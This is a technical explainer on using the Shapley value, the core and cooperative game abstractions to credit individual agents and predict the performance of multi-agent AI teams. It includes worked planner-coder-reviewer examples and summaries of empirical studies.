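# Predicting team performance and crediting individual agents with the Shapley value and cooperative game theory

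## Teams as cooperative games: the Shapley value and the core

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve together and how the members might divide it. Non-cooperative game theory, the other branch, models when each player acts, what each one knows, and what each stands to gain. Cooperative game theory leaves out the individual moves and assigns a single number to every group that could form. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that predictions from a detailed game can be very sensitive to the details, so a coarser description may lead to conclusions that do not depend on them.

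Economists and political scientists developed cooperative game theory by studying traders, landowners and parties in a parliament. AI researchers now apply it to teams of software agents because it addresses the problems of predicting what a given line-up of agents will achieve and working out how much of the result to credit to each one.

### What counts as a team

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines the usual cooperative set-up, in which each agent receives its own partial observation at every step and picks an action. The actions together determine the next state, and the environment returns one global reward that all the agents share. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement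 Learning* (2026) measures such a team by its expected total reward over time, with later rewards discounted. Because the reward is shared, an agent that did nothing useful in a successful run gets the same reward as the agent that made it succeed.

Developers of language-model teams more often start by assigning roles. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of AI coding systems, describes planning agents that split up a job, synthesis agents that write the code, verification agents that test or inspect it, and execution agents that run it. The members need not all be language models. In AgentCoder, one of the surveyed systems, a programmer agent writes the code, a test designer agent writes the tests, and an ordinary Python script runs the tests. The test designer works without reference to the code so that bugs in the code don't carry over into the tests. Commercial tools have begun to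 offer teams too. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which several copies of the company's coding agent share tasks and message each other.

In *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions*, Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2020) ask how well a group will perform together and how its members should be rewarded. Both questions are hard because agents affect one another. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of language-model teams, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that a hallucinated fact or a misrouted message can spread through later rounds of work until its source is hard to identify. A team's behaviour becomes harder to predict or diagnose as its agents depend more on each other.

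### The characteristic function

A coalition is any subset of the team's members, including a single agent or the whole team. The characteristic function v gives each coalition S a score v(S), the result that subset would achieve. The empty coalition scores 0 by convention.

In a made-up example, a planner, a coder and a reviewer work as a team on 100 programming tasks, and the team's score is the number it solves.

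| Coalition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Any one agent alone | 0 |
| Planner and coder | 50 |
| Planner and reviewer | 40 |
| Coder and reviewer | 35 |
| All three | 50 |

The numbers are a tenth of those in *The Core*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python library shapiq, where three researchers share a 500-dollar prize for a paper. The planner and coder do just as well without the reviewer as with it, but the reviewer adds a lot to either of them when the other is missing, and this matters for everything below.

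Describing a team by eight numbers takes some assumptions. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Lloyd Shapley defines v(S) as what a coalition can assuredly win whatever the other players do, and assumes that players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely. The first condition is easier to meet for cooperating agents than for rival traders, because the agents outside the coalition are absent and do not try to spoil its work. But somebody still has to decide what replaces an absent agent, because a coder that expects a plan needs some input. Transfers between agents are only bookkeeping, so 50 solved tasks can be split into shares such as 17.5 and 12.5 even though no agent holds half a task.

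A more serious doubt is whether the members of a language-model team determine its score at all. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that they may not, because the same subset can do better or worse depending on the order in which the agents run and who passes messages to whom. The entry "planner and coder: 50" is therefore well defined only once the developer has settled the workflow for those two agents.

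### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

Agent i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in the score when i joins, v(S with i) minus v(S). It depends on who is already in the coalition. The coder adds nothing to an empty team, 50 to the planner, 35 to the reviewer, and 10 to the planner and reviewer together. A credit rule needs some way to combine these four values.

The last of the four is easy to measure by removing one agent from the full team and seeing how far the score falls. The score falls by 15 tasks without the planner, 10 without the coder and 0 without the reviewer. These sum to 25, so using this measure alone would leave half of the team's score credited to no agent.

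Shapley's proposal was to use all of the answers. Suppose the team assembles one agent at a time, in random order, with every order equally likely, and each agent gets credit for the change in the score at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value is an agent's average credit over all the orders. Three agents can arrive in six orders:

| Joining order | Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
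| Planner, coder, reviewer | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Planner, reviewer, coder | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder, planner, reviewer | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Coder, reviewer, planner | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Reviewer, planner, coder | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Reviewer, coder, planner | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 105 | 75 |
| Shapley value (total ÷ 6) | 20 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Every row adds up to 50 because, in each order, the three agents together raise the score from 0 to 50. The averages therefore also add up to 50. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) use the same observation to prove the general case in *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes.

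Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them. For a team of n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is a sum over every coalition S that does not contain i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

|S| is the number of agents in S, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three agents, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two. The planner's Shapley value is therefore 0/3 + 50/6 + 40/6 + 15/3 = 20.

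Without the weights, the agents' credits would not add up to the team's total. A plain average of marginal contributions would give the planner 26.25, the coder 23.75 and the reviewer 18.75, which sum to 68.75, more tasks than the team solved. Acharya and de Raaij add that in a large team a plain average would depend almost entirely on middle-sized coalitions, because there are so many of them, whereas averaging over joining orders gives every coalition size equal weight. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra agent, so for larger teams people estimate Shapley values from a sample.

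The reviewer's Shapley value is 12.5 even though the full team completes just as many tasks without it. The credit comes from the two of the six orders in which the reviewer arrives second, when the coder or the planner has not yet joined. It adds 40 tasks in one and 35 in the other. Whether that is the right credit depends on the decision. A developer who is certain to keep the planner and the coder, and is deciding whether to keep paying for the reviewer, should look at its marginal contribution to the full team, which is 0.

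### The four axioms

Averaging over joining orders is not the only natural way to divide a team's value. Shapley justified it by writing down conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable division should meet and proving that only this rule meets them all. Most textbooks now give a version with four axioms.

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole team's score. In the example, they must total 50.
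- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. A fourth agent that only reformatted the finished code, and never changed the number of tasks solved, would get 0.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two separate scores, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits on the two. Scoring 60 database tasks and 40 interface tasks separately, and then adding the credits, must give the same answer as scoring all 100 at once.

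The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms in every game. Shapley proved this in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2009. The paper uses three axioms because its version of efficiency already implies that a null player gets nothing.

How convincing the theorem is depends on its axioms, and additivity is the one that people question. Serrano says that it has less ethical content than the others and serves mainly to keep the mathematics simple. Acharya and de Raaij allow that a reasonable rule might violate it. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with marginality, which requires that an agent whose marginal contributions are the same in two games get the same credit in both. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies marginality, efficiency and symmetry. So someone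 who finds additivity arbitrary can still arrive at the Shapley value if they accept that credit should depend only on marginal contributions.

### Superadditive and convex games

As Serrano notes, the name "efficiency" is slightly misleading. The axiom requires only that the rule divide up the full team's score, and doesn't guarantee that the full team was worth assembling. For that, the game needs to be superadditive, meaning that any two coalitions with no member in common score at least as much merged as they do separately: v(S and T together) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

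Acharya and de Raaij give a taxi ride as an example where this fails. Three students leave Harvard Square for different places, and a group's score is the money its members save by sharing a cab. Separate cabs would cost 10, 15 and 8 dollars. The second and third students can share one for 17 dollars and save 6. A cab for all three needs a long detour and costs 40 dollars, so it saves nothing. A team of agents would be in the same position if an extra member's messages distracted the others enough to lower the score. Credits that add up to the full team's score would then divide a smaller total than a smaller team could have earned.

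The three-agent example is superadditive, though only just. Adding the reviewer to the planner and coder leaves the score where it was.

Convexity is a stronger condition. In a convex game, an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. For example, a game is convex if each pair of agents has a weight of zero or more and a coalition's score is the sum of the weights of the pairs inside it. An agent who joins a larger coalition completes every pair it would complete in a smaller one inside it, and possibly more. The game with the planner, coder and reviewer is far from convex, because the reviewer adds 40 to the planner alone but 0 to the planner and coder together.

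### The core

The Shapley value gives a single division of the team's score. The core, the other main idea in the theory, is the set of divisions in which no coalition receives less in total than it could achieve alone. The economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 for trade between individuals, under the name "final settlements", and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959.

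A division in the core would have to give the planner and coder at least 50 between them, the planner and reviewer at least 40, and the coder and reviewer at least 35, a total of 125. Each agent belongs to two of the three pairs, so adding up the pairs' shares counts each agent twice, which gives 100 for any division of 50. At least one pair must therefore get less than its minimum, so the core is empty. The Shapley division of 20, 17.5 and 12.5 leaves all three pairs short, by 12.5, 7.5 and 5.

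A time-sharing argument also shows that the core is empty here. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, each player has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions it belongs to. If each agent spends half its time in each of its two pairs, every pair is active half the time, and the three pairs together produce 25 + 20 + 17.5 = 62.5, more than the full team's 50. Olga Bondareva proved in 1963, and Shapley in 1967, that the core is non-empty exactly when no such time-sharing plan produces more than the full team.

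If these agents were negotiating, an empty core would mean that some of them could always gain by leaving any deal for another. Suppose the planner and coder agree to take 25 each and give the reviewer nothing. The reviewer can offer the planner a partnership worth 40, with 27 for the planner and 13 for itself, so both gain. The coder now has nothing, so it offers the reviewer 15 out of 35 and keeps 20. That leaves the planner with nothing, so it offers the coder 25 out of 50, which restores the original split.

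How the core relates to the Shapley value becomes clearer if the full team's score goes up while the pairs keep theirs.

| Tasks solved by all three | Shapley values (planner, coder, reviewer) | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20, 17.5, 12.5 | Empty |
| 65 | 25, 22.5, 17.5 | Not empty, but the Shapley division is outside it |
| 80 | 30, 27.5, 22.5 | Contains the Shapley division |
| 95 | 35, 32.5, 27.5 | Contains the Shapley division; the game is convex |

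The core is non-empty once the full team's value reaches 62.5, the figure from the time-sharing plan. At 65 a stable division exists (28, 23 and 14 is one), but the Shapley values give the planner and coder only 47.5 together, and they could make 50 by themselves. The Shapley axioms therefore do not guarantee a stable division even when one exists. From 68.75 upwards the Shapley division is in the core, and from 90 the game is convex. In every convex game, the core is non-empty and contains the Shapley value. Where the core is empty, relaxed rules still produce a division. One example is the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible.

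### Deserved shares and predicted shares

Yan and colleagues distinguish two ways to interpret a share such as the planner's 20. It can be a judgement about what the member deserves for its contribution, or a forecast of what the member would get in real negotiations, on the reasoning that members who get too little will leave and deal among themselves.

Serrano uses the Shapley value as his example of the first reading and the core as his example of the second, and rightly warns that this oversimplifies, since Shapley himself moved between the two. His 1953 paper introduces the value as a way for players to evaluate the prospect of having to play a game, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, still defines it as an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects. In Shapley's 1967 examples, the value is a "fair division" when a landlord and his labourers share a crop. A few pages later, where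 traders hold single gloves worth a dollar a pair, the value gives "some credit for the bargaining power" of the side with too many gloves. With two right gloves and one left, the owner of the left glove gets two thirds of the dollar and each owner of a right glove gets a sixth. In a purely competitive market, the price of a right glove would fall to zero.

The Shapley value can also result from actual bargaining under suitable rules. In a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, which Serrano describes, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, and it takes effect if everybody accepts. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposer has to leave with nothing and the others continue without it. In the simplest version, a refused proposer always leaves. Once only two of the three agents remain, whichever gets to propose can keep the pair's whole score, because the other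 would score 0 alone. Before the proposer is chosen, each of the two can therefore expect half of that score.

When all three are present, a planner who proposes must offer the coder and reviewer the 17.5 each that they would expect after throwing it out, and it keeps 15. The coder must offer the other two 20 each and keeps 10. The reviewer must offer 25 each and keeps nothing. Averaged over the three possible proposers, the planner gets (15 + 20 + 25)/3 = 20, the coder (17.5 + 10 + 25)/3 = 17.5, and the reviewer (17.5 + 20 + 0)/3 = 12.5. These are the Shapley values. Other bargaining procedures can give different results. In one by Motty Perry and Philip Reny, any player can propose a deal to a smaller group at any time, and the group leaves if all its members agree. That procedure leads to the core when the core is non-empty and remains so for every smaller group. A forecast of how the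 parties will divide the total therefore depends on an accurate description of how they bargain.

Software agents may not bargain at all. Agents that train on a shared reward have no separate rewards to negotiate over, and AgentCoder's test executor is a script, so it cannot bargain by threatening to join another team. Some language-model agents do have their own interests. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), each agent tries to maximise its own reward, and the framework gives the agents a reason to cooperate by letting them communicate and bargain over shares. For such agents the predictive reading applies, and an empty core means that agreements may not hold.

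When a developer decides which agents take part, an empty core does not predict that any of them will leave, but it can still help the developer design the team. In the three-agent example, the core is empty because the third member adds too little to what the pairs already achieve. That might be a reason to change the reviewer's role or to run the planner and coder without the reviewer.

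## Defining the game: the players, the score and what replaces a missing agent

The coalition values for the planner, coder and reviewer were given. For a real team, a developer has to work them out, and must first decide who the players are, what the score measures, and what replaces an agent that a coalition leaves out. Each decision can change the credits even if the team stays the same. For this reason, *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines credit relative to a particular question about the team, not as a fixed property of an agent.

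### Choosing the players

A player can be anything a developer could remove from the team or replace, and is usually an agent with a role. In *Compositional RL* (2026), which evaluates and trains language models for joint reasoning, the players are the underlying models, and a model's credit is its expected usefulness averaged over every coalition it might join. This credit helps a developer choose which models to run, but revising a workflow requires credit for roles, which can differ a lot from credit for models.

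Suppose the planner and reviewer run on one model and the coder on another. The coder's Shapley value is 17.5 when the players are roles, but its model's value is 5 when the players are models. The coder's model adds 0 if it joins first. If it joins second, it adds 10 to the 40 tasks that the planner and reviewer solve without it. The average over these two orders is 5, and the other model gets 45. The coder loses credit because the game no longer includes the coalitions in which it helps only the planner or only the reviewer.

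Duplicate agents raise a similar problem. On WorkBench, a business-software benchmark, Lu and colleagues ran a team in which two agents both handled customer records and email, and adding the second brought no gain. If either of two such agents is enough to solve 10 extra tasks, the Shapley value gives each of them 5, while the leave-one-out difference gives each 0. Treating the pair as a single player gives the role the full 10 under both rules.

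Players can also be tools, such as the script that runs the tests in AgentCoder, or single messages. Treating messages as players would let a developer distinguish the round in which a reviewer caught a bug from the round in which it introduced one. But a run with ten messages has 1,024 subsets, and most of them make no sense because later messages reply to earlier ones. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) credits messages without forming coalitions, by comparing each message with others that the same agent might have written.

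### Choosing the score

A language-model team can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so v(S) has to be an average. Lu and colleagues define it as the expected score over a set of tasks and the randomness of the runs.

Because the Shapley value is additive, an agent's credit on a mixture of tasks is the weighted average of its credits on each kind of task. If a reviewer has a credit of 30 per hundred security fixes and 5 per hundred other tasks, its credit per hundred tasks is 7.5 when a tenth of them are security fixes and 17.5 when half are. A benchmark with few security fixes will therefore understate that reviewer's credit for a company that does many.

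The score can also include costs. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes subtracting the cost of running each agent from the score before computing Shapley values, so that an expensive agent does not get full credit for its quality alone. If running the planner, coder and reviewer costs the equivalent of 2, 9 and 1 solved tasks, their credits fall from 20, 17.5 and 12.5 to 18, 8.5 and 11.5, and the reviewer overtakes the coder. Each agent's cost can be subtracted directly from its own credit only when that cost is fixed. If a long plan makes the coder read more text and cost more, the planner's credit also falls by part of the extra cost.

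Scores that are ratios need more care. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores a stock-trading team by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The Sharpe ratios of two half-years do not add up to the ratio for the year, so credits from different periods cannot be combined by adding them. *HiveMind* also gives a score of 0 to any coalition that cannot produce a trade. Such a coalition therefore outscores one that trades but earns less than the risk-free rate, because the second coalition's Sharpe ratio is negative.

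The ranking of agents can depend heavily on the score. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a team of language-model agents for medical consultations, by replacing the model behind one agent at a time and measuring diagnostic accuracy and performance on ethics questions. The agents' ranking on ethics was nearly the reverse of their ranking on accuracy. Replacing the model behind the "specialist" agent lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain from any replacement. Replacing the model behind the "safety reviewer" lowered the ethics score by 0.08 and accuracy by 0.01. The accuracy differences are small, and the result comes from one team and one replacement model. Even so, replacing three agents chosen using the audit raised the ethics score by 4 points without lowering accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered it by 4.6 points.

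### Choosing what replaces a missing agent

The audit's two outcomes differ because removing an agent is a different change from replacing its model. A coalition without the coder still has to run, and the absent-agent rule determines how. The credit measures something different under each commonly used rule.

| Absent-agent rule | Question that the credit answers |
|---|---|
| Run a smaller team | What would the team lose if the developer dropped this agent? |
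| No-op action: the agent stays in place and does nothing | What does the agent's activity add? |
| Random action | How much better is the agent than chance? |
| Default policy | How much better is the agent than a chosen fallback? |
| Average over the agent's current policy | Was this action better than what the agent usually does here? |
| Empty message | What do later agents gain from reading this agent's message? |
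| Substitute agent | What would the team lose by giving the role to this replacement? |

Running a smaller team comes closest to the textbook idea of a coalition, but it requires deciding who does the missing agent's work. *PublicAgent* (2025) tested a team of four specialist agents for analysing public data, removing one at a time and leaving its work to an orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. Across five language models, the version without the analysis agent lost 76–100% of its comparisons with the full team. Those figures reflect the specialist's advantage over an orchestrator doing the same work, which is smaller than the value of having the work done at all.

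Some teams cannot run without a particular agent. The trading team in *HiveMind* has three analysts, three agents that write bullish, bearish and neutral outlooks, and a trader that makes the final decision, and no coalition without the trader can trade. Lu and colleagues object that scoring such coalitions 0 confuses an agent's skill with its position. In a team of one analyst and one trader, where neither scores anything alone, the Shapley value gives each half the team's score, however good the trader's decisions are.

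The no-op, random and default-policy rules suit agents in simulated worlds, where an agent's body stays in the environment even when its policy is switched off. In *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025), agents outside the coalition follow a baseline policy, which can be random, inactive or an earlier, weaker version of the agent. If the baseline is the earlier version, an agent's credit measures what its later training added.

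Averaging over the agent's current policy produces credits that are useful for training but not for comparing team members. The credit is the expected reward after the chosen action minus the expected reward over all the actions the agent might have taken, so every agent's credits average to zero. For example, a coder that always writes the same excellent program always gets a credit of 0.

### A reversed ranking

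The original values for the planner, coder and reviewer came from running smaller teams. Suppose the developer instead keeps all three roles filled by giving the job of each agent outside the coalition to a smaller, cheaper model.

| Agents in the coalition | Tasks solved, others removed | Tasks solved, others replaced by a small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 |
| Planner | 0 | 36 |
| Coder | 0 | 42 |
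| Reviewer | 0 | 36 |
| Planner and coder | 50 | 50 |
| Planner and reviewer | 40 | 42 |
| Coder and reviewer | 35 | 48 |
| All three | 50 | 50 |
| **Shapley values (planner, coder, reviewer)** | **20, 17.5, 12.5** | **5, 11, 4** |

When substitutes replace missing agents, the empty coalition is a team made up entirely of substitutes, which solves 30 tasks. Subtracting 30 from every coalition's score gives the empty coalition its conventional score of 0. The credits then add up to 20, the number of tasks the original team solves beyond the substitutes' 30.

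The planner has the highest credit under removal, but under replacement the coder's credit is more than twice the planner's. The order of their leave-one-out differences also reverses, with the planner's falling from 15 to 2 and the coder's from 10 to 8. Planning matters a great deal in this team, but a small model can do it nearly as well, so keeping the planner on the expensive model because of its credit of 20 under removal would put money in the wrong place.

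### Experiments comparing the rules

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) made an early comparison of ways to replace a missing agent in teams trained by reinforcement learning. It tried three replacements: no action, random actions, and actions taken from a randomly chosen teammate. It estimated Shapley values for three predators chasing a faster prey and for six agents picking apples in Harvest, a game where trees stop producing if the agents strip them.

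The agents compared similarly with one another under all three rules, but the sizes of their credits differed. In Harvest, credits under the no-op and borrowed-action rules differed by 73.1 reward units on average, while those under the random and borrowed-action rules differed by 20.5. These gaps are large for a team of six that earned about 450 units.

Heuillet and colleagues recommended the no-op rule as the most faithful, arguing that randomly moving agents hit the edges of the map and destroy trees, which lowers everyone's credit. That explanation is incomplete. Shapley values add up to the full team's score minus the score of a team made up entirely of stand-ins, and the full team's score is the same under every rule. Lower total credit therefore means that the team of randomly moving agents scored higher than the motionless one, probably because agents that wander pick some apples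 by accident.

A follow-up test provides better support for the no-op rule. One Harvest agent had a credit near zero under that rule, and when Heuillet and colleagues deleted it from the game, the team still earned about 450 and the other agents' credits hardly changed. The no-op rule and the smaller-team rule therefore gave consistent results for that agent.

The most thorough recent comparison is by Lu and colleagues, who tested language-model teams on crafting items in Minecraft (the PlanCraft benchmark), office work, web research and programming. They compared four methods: removing an agent, having a language model predict the result of removing it, replacing its model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and giving it an automatically improved prompt. For PlanCraft, they measured how evenly each method divided credit among the agents, from 0 (one agent gets it all) to 1 (every agent gets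 the same).

| Rule | No communication | All agents talk to each other | Orchestrator directs the others | Orchestrator, and workers also talk to each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Imagined removal | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Replaced model | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Improved prompt | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |

In teams with an orchestrator, removal concentrates credit on the agents that keep the system running, while model replacement spreads it out because every role stays filled. But when all agents talked to each other and nobody directed them, replacement gave the most concentrated credit.

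Imagined removal used about a fifth as many tokens as real removal on PlanCraft, but it was inaccurate. The judge's prediction was wrong in 30–52% of cases, usually because it predicted success when the reduced team failed. For teams led by an orchestrator, always guessing the coalitions' average score would have been more accurate than any judge model's predictions. A more capable judge did not help, since GPT-5.4 overestimated more than the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the workers communicated only through the orchestrator, the judges ranked the coalitions moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.67–0.80, so their predictions might be useful for a rough ranking. When the workers also talked to each other, the correlations were close to zero (−0.08 to 0.14).

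Lu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of rule affects what a developer should do next. *HiveMind* uses removal to find the weakest agent and then rewrites its prompt. When Lu and colleagues used that method to choose which agent's prompt to improve, the teams solved 44.2% of tasks on average. When they instead chose the agent by measuring the effect of the improved prompts, the teams solved 48.0% with the leave-one-out difference and 49.1% with the Shapley value. An agent whose absence hurts the team does not necessarily have the most room for improvement.

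### Why deleting a message shifts the estimate

The easiest way to remove an agent from a language-model team is to delete its message and let the others continue. Chen and colleagues prove that this changes what the later agents read, which shifts the credits, and that running the team more times does not remove the shift.

Suppose the coder's prompt is the task followed by the planner's plan, word for word. The plan can be recovered from the prompt, so a prompt with a plan is never identical to a prompt with a gap. The proof compares the distributions of these two kinds of prompt by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Here it is at least 1 minus the probability that the planner writes nothing. Planners almost never write nothing,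 so the distance is close to 1.

The proof then turns to the reward. Let V be the team's expected reward, given what the coder reads. The shift B is the average of V with the planner's messages in place minus the average of V with the gap, and it obeys

|B| ≤ (largest V − smallest V) × total variation distance.

Running the team more times gives a more precise estimate of each average, but it does not change either average or the difference between them.

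B can differ between agents, which can change how their outputs rank against each other. Suppose the planner is equally likely to write a good plan, after which the team succeeds 70% of the time, or a poor one, after which it succeeds 50% of the time. With a blank plan, the team succeeds 40% of the time. The good plan is worth +10 points and the poor plan −10 compared with the planner's average of 60%, or +30 and +10 compared with a blank. Switching to the blank adds 20 points to both, so the good plan still ranks above the poor one. Now suppose good and poor reviews are also equally likely, and the team succeeds 62% of the time after a good review, 58% after a poor one and 60% after a blank one. The good review is worth +2 under either comparison, so it ranks above the poor plan when both are compared with their averages, but below it when both are compared with a blank.

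Chen and colleagues call the extra 20 points a bias because they want to compare a message with the others the agent could have sent. The 20 points should count when measuring what the planner is worth to the team. Even then, a blank is an imperfect test, because a developer who dropped the planner would also remove references to a plan from the coder's prompt.

The proof guarantees that the later agents read something different, but the effect on the reward could still be zero. To measure that effect, Chen and colleagues ran a small language model in three roles (a reasoner, an actor and a verifier) on 150 mathematics problems and deleted the reasoner's message. They examined the problems where that message had the most influence on the final answer. B was exactly zero in only 3 of the 52 cases where the reasoner's alternative messages led to different success rates, but in 22 of the 23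 cases where they all led to the same rate.

The shifts on those 52 problems went in both directions and averaged only +0.02, but their average absolute size was 0.20, or 20 points of success rate. Part of that is probably noise from the limited number of runs, since the average absolute size was still 0.172 in the half of the sample where the message had the least influence. The experiment shows that deletion can distort the credit on individual problems, but the typical size of the distortion remains uncertain. Filling the gap with a fixed placeholder message made no detectable difference (p = 0.92).

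### When order matters

A characteristic function gives each set of agents one score, regardless of the order in which they work. Suppose the planner and the coder solve 50 tasks when the coder follows the planner's plan, but 0 when the coder writes its program before the plan arrives. The score for the pair could reasonably be 50, 0 or the average, 25, but a reader couldn't tell from any of these that the order mattered.

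The joining orders in the Shapley value do not help with this. They are used to average marginal contributions, and the calculation assumes that planner and coder score 50 together whichever joined first. Routing causes the same problem, since a reviewer whose comments go back to the coder is worth more than one whose comments go into a log file. Jiang and colleagues give conditions under which scores for sets of agents are enough. These include that the value depends only on which agents take part, and that no agent's work hides another's or depends on the order.

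One solution is to score every ordered line-up separately. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review, calls the resulting table a generalised characteristic function. The table grows quickly, since seven agents form 128 coalitions but 13,700 ordered ones. *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience* (2024) notes that the ordinary Shapley value can give unintuitive shares in such games, and points to two extensions. Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik's 1994 extension credits an agent with the change in score when it joins at the end of the line. In the planner and coder example, the coder gets 50 in one order and 0 in the other, and the planner gets 0 in both, so their credits are 25 and 0. Estela Sánchez and Gustavo Bergantiños's 1997 extension also averages over all the places in the line where the agent could have joined, and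 gives each of them 12.5. Both divisions add up to 25, the average score over the two orders, so the team's total credit is reduced by an order that no sensible developer would use.

If some agents always have to come before others, a developer can leave out the impossible orders. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes a version of the Shapley value by Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern (1992) that does this. If the planner must come before the coder and the reviewer, only two of the six joining orders remain, and the credits become 0 for the planner, 30 for the coder and 20 for the reviewer. The planner gets nothing because it always joins first and a plan alone solves no tasks. The remaining line-ups are realistic, but the credits are misleading about who matters, because no other agent in this version can start without the planner.

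Keeping the workflow fixed is simpler. Lu and colleagues include the team's roles, message routes and rules for running without an absent agent in the definition of the game, so the credits apply only to that workflow. If the developer later rearranges the team, they need new runs to get the coalition values.

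## Predicting how an untried team will perform

Once a developer has settled the workflow, the scoring method and the absent-agent rule, every line-up has a definite score, but the developer has to run the line-up to find it. Running every line-up soon gets expensive. A pool of 36 agents contains 7,140 possible trios, and adding one agent creates another 630. A developer can instead run some of the line-ups, fit a model of v to the results, and use the model to predict the rest.

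### Interaction weights

One way to model v is to give every group of agents a weight and to add up the weights of all the groups inside a team. An agent's own weight is its score alone. A pair's weight is the pair's score minus the two agents' own weights, so it is positive when two agents achieve more together than the sum of what they achieve alone. A trio's weight is what remains of its score after subtracting the weights of its three members and its three pairs. Larger groups follow the same pattern. If ω(S) is the interaction weight of group S, then

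v(C) = Σ ω(S), summed over every non-empty group S inside C.

In the three-agent example, each agent scores 0 alone, so each agent's own weight is 0. The pair weights are 50 for planner and coder, 40 for planner and reviewer, and 35 for coder and reviewer. These add up to 125, but the full team solves only 50 tasks, so the trio's weight is −75. It is negative because the agents' contributions overlap.

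As Yan and colleagues note, this form can represent any characteristic function, and it makes the Shapley value easy to calculate. Each weight is split equally among the members of its group:

φᵢ = Σ ω(S) / |S|, summed over every group S that contains agent i.

The planner gets half of 50, half of 40 and a third of −75, which is 25 + 20 − 25 = 20, the same as the average over joining orders.

A complete set of weights for 36 agents has about 69 billion entries. A cooperative game abstraction of order k keeps only the weights of groups with at most k agents and sets the others to zero. An order-1 abstraction treats a team as the sum of its members and needs 36 weights. Order 2 adds the pairs and needs 666, and order 3 needs 7,806. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou studied the order-2 version in 1994 to find out how hard the Shapley value is to compute. Yan and colleagues extended it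 to any order and studied how to learn the weights from past results.

### Fitting the weights

If the developer has a score for each past team, the standard method is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of (predicted score − actual score)² over those teams. Because a prediction is a sum of weights, this is an ordinary linear regression. Each team is a row, each group of up to k agents is a column, and an entry is 1 if the team contains the whole group and 0 otherwise. In an order-2 model, the row for a trio has six ones, three for its members and three for its pairs.

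Sometimes the records show only which of two teams won. Yan and colleagues then use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two teams' strengths into a probability:

P(team A beats team B) = exp(v(A)) / [exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B))].

Two teams of equal strength each win half the time, and a team that is 0.62 stronger wins about 65% of the time. Fitting searches for the weights that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Adding the same constant to every team's strength doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary.

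### A test on simulated agents

Yan and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated world where they could run every team and check its forecasts. Three agents have a limited time to reach three landmarks. The team's score depends on the distances between agents and landmarks, and collisions reduce it, so a good team sends one agent to each landmark and avoids collisions.

The researchers trained 12 teams of three, then mixed the 36 agents into all 7,140 possible trios, which they ran over 100,000 episodes. They fitted the models to 50% of the trios, used 10% to tune the settings and kept 40% for testing. For comparison, they fitted DeepSets, a neural network design that takes a set as input and can represent much more complicated interactions.

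| Model | Mean squared error on test trios |
|---|---|
| Order 1: own weights only | 0.79 |
| Order 2: own weights and pair weights | 0.07 |
| DeepSets | 0.042 |

Adding pair weights removed about 90% of the additive model's error. Pairs of agents from the same original team had much higher fitted weights than pairs from different teams. This makes sense because agents that train together learn to coordinate, and that skill does not carry over fully to new partners.

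Yan and colleagues then used each model to choose, for each of the 36 agents, the two partners that it predicted would make the best trio, excluding the agent's original teammates. The order-2 model and DeepSets both chose trios that achieved about 95% or more of the best available score. The additive model chose poorly because it has to recommend nearly the same strong partners to every agent. The order-2 model did better than DeepSets despite its larger average error. This is possible because average error counts every trio equally, while choosing teammates only requires getting the best few trios right.

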